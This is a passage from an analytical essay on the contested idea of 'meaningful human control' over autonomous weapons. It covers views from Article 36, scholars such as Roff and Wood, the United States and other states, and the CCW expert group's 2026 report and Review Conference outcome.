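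Roff is right about Article 36's papers, which accept weapons that nobody can steer after launch. ICRAC's demand for a means to abort every attack comes closer to the view she rejects. The weakness of her own reading is that every organised army already has processes and rules. If having them were enough, a promise of meaningful human control would exclude very little. Article 36 made the same complaint about the British pledge in 2013. The joint paper avoided this problem by requiring a human legal judgement for each attack at the tactical level. In 2024 Roff still called the attack the correct unit of analysis, but added that in a weapons review the level may not matter if armies can use the weapon lawfully.

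Her example is a combat aircraft that flies to given coordinates, assesses threats, selects and fires a missile, and returns home. She says it could be completely permissible under meaningful human control, or it could fail that standard. That depends on rules the essay doesn't specify.

#### A "political concept"

Roff also reports that Moyes privately called meaningful human control a "political concept", designed to get states to discuss a binding prohibition. Article 36 had said much the same in public. In its *Statement to CCW, 13 Nov 2014*, it told governments that it wanted the talks to lead to new international rules. Its background paper of April 2016 says that Article 36 had always presented the phrase as a way of "structuring a productive debate", without claiming to conclude it. Roff's paper with Moyes says that the decision about where to draw the line "will be political, rather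 than purely technical".

The private remark matters less because Article 36 did not present the phrase as a finished legal test. Roff's more serious complaint is that after 2013 the organisation supplied little of the content armies would need, such as how the concept applies to doctrine and training. This is only partly fair. The four elements and the 2017 questions for weapons reviewers supply some content, but neither defines how much control is sufficient.

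#### Is the American standard the same?

Roff argued in a December 2016 paper that meaningful human control and the American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", mean essentially the same thing, and repeated the claim in 2024. Her main evidence is that the US military's law of war manual, like the joint paper, places the duties of distinction and proportionality on persons, not on weapons. She also finds that commanders' duties match the American ideas of positive and negative control.

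When the December paper appeared, Article 36 emphasised a different side of it. According to *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016), an announcement on its website, Roff's argument implied "serious limitations" on the deployment of autonomous weapons. It also implied that systems capable of learning were unacceptable, because commanders would struggle to know their likely effects. If the two standards are equivalent, the American one should imply the same limits, but Roff's essay gives no evidence that the United States accepts them.

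Agreement about whom the law binds doesn't show that the two standards permit the same weapons. No one can check that while the meanings of "meaningful" and "appropriate" remain unsettled, and the Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* notes that the US directive leaves "appropriate" undefined. The claim that the standards are equivalent does support Article 36's view that the choice of adjective is secondary. Scharre, who had criticised the phrase "meaningful human control" in the CNAS primer, similarly told the UN in 2017 that the specific term mattered less than continued work on its meaning.

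Roff doubts that this work has achieved much. After ten years, she sees wide support for meaningful human control but little added clarity, and she compares the standards for "meaningful" to sliding goalposts. Her assessment is informed, but it doesn't examine particular proposals that would settle those standards.

### Strict control unless states agree otherwise

The ICRAC members Amoroso and Tamburrini made one such proposal in 2019, suggesting strict control by default, with exceptions agreed by states. They developed it in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), where they derive the required level of control from three jobs a human must do. The person must prevent a malfunctioning weapon from causing unlawful harm, be someone a court can hold criminally responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives.

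States would turn these aims into "if-then" rules. For example, if a weapon only defends against incoming objects and operates in a sufficiently structured setting, then a person must supervise it and be able to override it. A state that wanted a new exception would have to notify the others and give legal and ethical reasons.

As an exception, the 2019 proposal allowed supervision with a veto for systems that defend sites or vehicles with people in them, but the 2021 version suggests limiting this to defence against objects such as missiles. It also loosens the exclusion of weapons that work without human involvement after activation. These could be acceptable if limits on space and time are so strict that the targeting decisions can be reliably traced to human operators. A salvo of missiles fired at one identified line of tanks would be acceptable, even if the missiles divide the tanks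 among themselves. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not make an exception for a Brimstone that searches a designated box, because the weapon then appears to make the targeting decision.

They also reply, in effect, to Crootof that even if autonomous weapons came to outperform soldiers on average, the weapons might still make disastrous mistakes that a person would easily avoid. Researchers have made image-recognition systems mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. This is a good reason to keep a person involved where that person has time to notice the error, but it doesn't resolve Crootof's case, in which stricter control raises the expected number of deaths. In that case, the scheme would have to rely on an agreed exception.

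On accountability, they accept her diagnosis but reject state liability as a substitute for criminal responsibility, because compensating victims and punishing individuals serve different purposes. They believe sufficiently strict control would preserve the link between a crime and a person. It would make unforeseen targeting decisions rarer, though some accidents would still not be crimes.

The proposal gives "meaningful" more definite content than either Crootof or Roff does. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that negotiable exceptions will reassure states that own defensive systems such as Iron Dome. But because exceptions need international agreement, the default also gives every party a say over its rivals' future weapons. A government that wants to remain free to choose its own future weapons has a strong reason not to join, and it can block the treaty in the CCW.

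### A ban in disguise?

Nathan Wood (2026), a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, accepts that weapons should be under meaningful human control. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, an article in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, he argues that some definitions of such control are disguised bans. He attributes one such definition to Article 36 and Human Rights Watch, because they require control over "individual attacks". If this means direct control during each strike, it rules out every weapon that selects and attacks targets without human oversight at the time, including some missile defences. It could also exclude a bomb that splits into several warheads, if each warhead's strike counts as an attack.

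The charge depends on a reading that Article 36 doesn't share. Wood himself notes in a footnote that an "attack" in international law can be a larger concerted effort and need not be a single strike, as Article 36 also says. Article 36 also doesn't require anyone to guide a weapon throughout an attack. "Disguise" is a strange word for an organisation that has openly called for a ban since 2013, as Wood acknowledges. His criticism better fits a group that defines unacceptable weapons by their lack of meaningful control and then treats every weapon without live oversight as lacking it.

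Wood thinks people can establish control in advance. His example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. The user can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or deploy it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out. The user can also restrict its range and operating time, and require matching readings from several sensors before it fires. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", where people set the weapon's rules, and the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out. He says people need to be in the first but not the second. Article 36 located human control over existing weapons in much the same limits on area, time and target profile.

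He then distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which a person offloads it. A commander who understands the anti-tank weapon and sends it to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square is extending their will. An analyst who approves whatever targets a decision-support program recommends may be offloading theirs, even though they make every final choice. So a person can have meaningful control over an autonomous weapon and lack it over a program that only gives advice. This conclusion is consistent with Article 36's fire-button example.

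Wood and Article 36 differ more over what control has to achieve. Wood says that someone who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun but uses it negligently or criminally. Similarly, he considers the anti-tank weapon under control when it hits a bulldozer, if the commander knew that it might. Article 36 is concerned with control over the attack, including its effects on civilians, so a person with no idea where the bullets will land would fail its test. Wood's definition separates control from lawful use, but it makes "meaningful" a weaker safeguard. He also says that users must be competent enough to foresee reasonably what a system will do, which is hard to reconcile with his example of the blind shooter.

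Wood also excludes weapons that continue to learn in the field, and says that responsible use will require narrow limits on area and time. So he and Article 36 might well reach the same verdict on the three-day search of a province. Neither gives a general measure of how narrow the limits must be.

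## State objections and the attempt to negotiate a definition

Governments also complained that the phrase was vague and, unlike scholars, could withhold consent. At the April 2015 CCW meeting, Denmark was among the supporters of meaningful human control, while France thought the idea too vague. Israel remarked that even delegations that used the phrase understood it differently. The chair's official report of the meeting recorded criticisms that the concept was "too vague, subjective and unclear" and would bring ambiguity into the law on targeting. Military lawyers have long experience with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. If commanders also owed a duty of "meaningful" control, a lawyer could not easily tell whether a strike that satisfied those rules was lawful.

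The chair also noted a widespread understanding that a weapon needs some kind of human control to be legally and ethically acceptable. Delegates therefore broadly accepted Article 36's first premise but disagreed about what followed from it.

Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, reported that in November 2015 Israel again called the concept vague, while the United States called it "too narrow" and tantamount to a ban on autonomous weapons. Five months later, in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016), the American delegation shared the concern that the term was subjective and hard to understand. The two American complaints are consistent only if the United States worried that others would give an undefined term a strict meaning. Russia, later a leading opponent of new rules, welcomed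 the April 2015 meeting for reaffirming the importance of "meaningful human control". Horowitz and Scharre feared that governments could repeat the phrase without agreeing on anything, and Russia's endorsement illustrates this concern.

### The American case against "control"

American policy rests on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States explained the standard to the Group of Governmental Experts in a working paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018).

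"Appropriate" is meant to be flexible. The right level of human judgement can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a single weapon. The Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot defences hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could, so less human involvement may be better in these systems. This is a good argument against requiring a person to approve every shot, but a weak one against Article 36, which had not proposed a single limit for every weapon either.

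The more distinctive American objection is to the word "control". An operator may control every part of a weapon and still press a button by reflex whenever the computer recommends a strike. In the American view, that operator exercises little judgement, if any. Automation can also serve users' intentions better by taking control away from them. For example, a US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and returns it to the pilot once the danger has passed. The United States concludes that control is a useful means of complying with the law but should not be an end in itself.

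The operator in this example is much like the person in Article 36's fire-button example. Both sides reject the arrangement, but Article 36 says the person lacks meaningful control and the United States says the person lacks judgement. The American paper is mostly about control over the weapon, whereas Article 36 asked for control over the attack. To that extent the American objection is about wording, which fits Roff's claim that the two standards are equivalent.

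The practical measures also overlap. The United States describes confining an autonomous system to an enemy headquarters complex, or giving it sensors that respond only to signals civilian objects generally do not emit. The directive requires a weapon to finish its engagement within the time its users intended, and otherwise to stop or request more human input. An attack on an authorised target can count as "unintended" if, for example, the parties have agreed a ceasefire since the authorisation. Article 36 was also concerned that a commander's intentions could change after launch.

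But the two sides judge some weapons differently. The United States lists the SMArt 155, a sensor-fused artillery shell like the one in Article 36's 2013 memo, among the weapons that have increased states' control over force. It reasons that a shell with sensors carries out the user's intention better than an unguided one, but the sensors could still guide the shell accurately to the wrong target, such as a school bus.

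### Existing law and the British position

In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States argued that international humanitarian law already provides the applicable prohibitions and regulations. The law requires people, not machines, to distinguish targets and weigh civilian harm, as Article 36 also holds. The United States added that new restrictions could hinder more precise weapons and favour "dumb" ones that endanger civilians more.

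The United States wanted states to spell out how the law applies. With Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea, it proposed draft articles under which a combatant may rely on a machine to select and engage targets only in good faith and with due diligence. Whether such reliance is lawful may depend on how well the function is expected to perform, what alternatives exist and how urgent the situation is. These factors give a lawyer more specific guidance than the words "appropriate" or "meaningful", but they don't settle how much a commander must know about the target area before relying on the machine.

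Britain took a similar view of the law. In April 2015 the Foreign Office told the *Guardian* that it saw no need for a prohibition because humanitarian law already regulated the area sufficiently. At that month's CCW meeting, Britain and France said they did not intend to acquire fully autonomous weapons. Article 36 welcomed the assurance but argued that if states did not want such weapons, they should write a ban into law instead of discussing how existing law would apply to them.

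Article 36 also told the meeting that national weapons reviews would not be enough. Few states comply with the duty to conduct them, and those that do reveal little, follow no common method and interpret the rules differently. Reviewers also have no guidance on how much human control a lawful weapon needs. They assess a weapon's normal, intended use, and Article 36 asked what would keep an army to that use if, for instance, the weapon was meant only for defence.

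These are strong objections to relying on reviews alone. They also create a difficulty for Article 36's remedy, a treaty on meaningful human control, because much the same reviewers would have to apply it. Without a clearer standard or outside scrutiny, those reviewers could disagree about what "meaningful" means, as they already disagree about existing law.

### When judgement becomes nominal

Flexible judgement can shrink to little more than approving what a computer proposes. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani illustrate this with Lavender, an Israeli system that generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in Gaza after October 2023. They write that operators often spent only twenty seconds on each target before authorising a strike.

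The twenty-second figure comes from an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site Local Call, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. One of them described spending about twenty seconds on a target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The figure is therefore testimony about how some officers worked, not a measured average. The investigation also reported that the system was known to be wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify people as terrorists and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

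Lavender recommended people as targets, but humans approved and carried out the strikes, so it is not an autonomous weapon. If the testimony is accurate, a human was "in the loop" every time, but the American paper of 2018 had already classed reflexive approval as little or no judgement. The example therefore shows how hard the American standard is to enforce, but doesn't refute it. A government can describe twenty seconds of review as appropriate in an urgent campaign, and the word "appropriate" is too vague to prove it wrong. "Meaningful" would have the same weakness until states agreed what an operator must know or check.

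### A compromise phrase

From 2024 the Dutch chair of the Group of Governmental Experts, Robert in den Bosch, tried to write that agreement into a "rolling text", a draft he revised after each round of talks. Its central phrase became "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This combined "appropriate" and "judgement" from the American standard with the "control" that Article 36 and many states wanted. The word "context" addressed the complaint that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon.

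Delegates then had to define the new phrase. The chair submitted a background paper on it in 2025, and delegations were still debating its meaning that September, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). Article 36 had predicted in 2016 that states would have to define the phrase whichever adjective they chose.

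States had by then supplied some of the content. In the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), the legal scholar Masoud Zamani sets out the elements of control that the UN Secretary-General had drawn from governments' submissions in 2024. People should have:

- enough information about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with the law;
- the ability to exercise the judgement that humanitarian law requires;
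- the ability to limit the weapon's tasks and targets, and the duration, area and scale of its use;
- the ability to change its mission, and to interrupt or deactivate it.

The list resembles Article 36's key elements of 2016, which is good evidence that the phrase structured discussion as the organisation intended. But Zamani finds no clear, enforceable standard in it. Some munitions cannot be recalled once activated, so a strict duty to keep them interruptible would forbid them. He also asks whether the list would allow a system that replaces the staff officers who plan an operation, provided that someone can switch it off. If people need only exercise the judgement that humanitarian law requires, states that disagree about existing law will also disagree about control.

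According to Mako and Al-Thani, more than 70 states at the group's March 2026 session supported a binding standard of either "meaningful human control" or the compromise phrase. The United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. This wording resembles the draft articles' references to good faith and due diligence. It focuses more on whether commanders acted honestly and carefully than on whether they could foresee and limit what the weapon would do. An officer who sends a weapon to search a province for three days might honestly believe the attack is lawful and prepare it carefully, while knowing little about what the weapon will encounter.

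The American refusal is evidence that vagueness was not the main obstacle. The phrase the United States rejected already contained "appropriate" and "judgement", and its own alternative is no more precise. The United States had, however, consistently objected to the word "control" since at least 2018. Article 36's reply that every adjective is equally vague never addressed this objection to the noun.

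### Article 36's proposal for a treaty

Article 36 had meanwhile proposed rules of its own for a short treaty in *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024), its submission to the UN Secretary-General that May. Users would have to understand what triggers the weapon, evaluate the place where they mean to use it, and limit the duration and area of its operation enough to apply existing law meaningfully. The treaty would ban systems that nobody can use in this way, and all autonomous weapons that target people directly.

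The American charge that meaningful human control amounts to a ban is only partly correct under the proposal. Missile defences such as Iron Dome and Aegis would remain lawful because their users understand what triggers them, can control where and for how long they operate, and aim them at weapons instead of people. Autonomous weapons that target people would be banned. Article 36 considers it dehumanising to let a machine's processing determine who is harmed, and it doubts that such a weapon would spare wounded or surrendering soldiers. Because the ban rests partly on a moral view, agreeing on a definition of control would not settle the dispute over it.

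For other weapons the threshold is still open, since users must understand and limit the system "sufficiently". Article 36 now defends this by arguing that states should adopt general rules first and then test particular technologies against them, including in national reviews. For example, whether a commander sufficiently understands a machine-learning system that recognises tanks would depend on how that system works and what it is used for. This approach is reasonable for a treaty meant to outlast today's technology, and it weakens the American argument that new standards would soon be obsolete. But states would ratify the treaty before knowing how strictly others would read it.

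### The experts' report of September 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The legal scholar Aurel Sari, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), calls it a significant diplomatic breakthrough because states had agreed on a set of elements for an instrument. The report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

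This wording defines a weapon by what it can do without an operator's intervention, whereas the definition Article 36 proposed in 2016 depends on whether the necessary human control is missing. A weapon can fit this wording and still be used under close limits, so states could agree on which weapons they were discussing without agreeing on how much control is enough.

Sari doubts that even this much is settled. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. The final text requires only that they operate together, which might cover a distant sensor that sometimes feeds data to a missile battery. Article 36 made a related point in 2024, arguing that an autonomous weapon is a process and not an object, so the same armed drone is part of one when a separate computer directs its fire at a target but not when a person does.

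The provisions on the human role were among the last in dispute. According to the United Nations' transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair circulated a new draft on 3 September and reserved paragraphs 34 to 37 for informal talks that evening because many delegations saw them as a package. He said one provision essentially followed the group's 2023 report, with additions to make it operational. Armenia's delegate welcomed the draft for keeping human judgement, accountability and a responsible human chain of command and control.

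States agreed in the 2023 report that control over weapon systems is needed to uphold humanitarian law. The United States accepts that wording but says that software and autonomous functions can provide the control. Its position is close to that of Crootof's State Z, which considers good programming sufficient control. States therefore agreed on the word "control" without agreeing on what a person has to do.

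Press reports before the November conference said that the United States and Russia had succeeded in getting safeguards removed from the text. On 3 September, the chair said he had deleted an earlier paragraph 34, which according to Austria dealt with manufacturing and other matters. He explained that some delegations, which he did not name, would not accept "shall" because it suggested a treaty, while "should" might weaken states' existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum basis for going further. The record supports the claim that the text became weaker, but does not establish that the United States and Russia were responsible.

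France and Portugal stressed that the text was not a treaty, and Britain expected legal and technical experts to keep discussing what the text's principles meant. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the final report a sufficient foundation for negotiations, though the report did not reflect all the progress made.

By 4 September, 76 states, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, had supported negotiating on the basis of the group's text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). It notes that these states were referring to versions from before the final week's changes. Their support shows that a majority of the parties thought the concept definite enough to negotiate over, but not that they agreed on its definition.

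### The mandate of November 2026

The CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, was to decide the next step. In October, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years, ending in a "draft protocol" by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A protocol would bind the states that joined it. A group of seven countries had wanted the draft a year sooner.

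The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker agreement. States pledged further talks to develop new rules within two years but left open whether the rules would be legally binding, according to Reuters in *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and negotiators spent the last night arguing over a few words. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law called it "disappointing" but said it could have been much worse.

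Article 36 replied to the charge that the term was vague by saying that states would negotiate its definition. After more than a decade, states have produced lists of elements, a compromise phrase and a text that many governments want to develop further. They have not agreed on how much control is enough, or on whether any minimum should bind them. The consensus rule explains part of this, but even the majority that supports negotiations has not agreed on when a search area becomes too large or an operator knows too little.

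In 2024 Article 36 had already asked for negotiations in a forum open to all states that no single country can block. The United States defends the CCW because it works by consensus, and warns that efforts elsewhere could fragment the rules. After the November conference, some observers and former military officials also said that states should be prepared to consider a process outside the CCW. Such a process could define meaningful human control without American, Russian or Israeli consent, but the resulting treaty would not bind those countries unless they joined.
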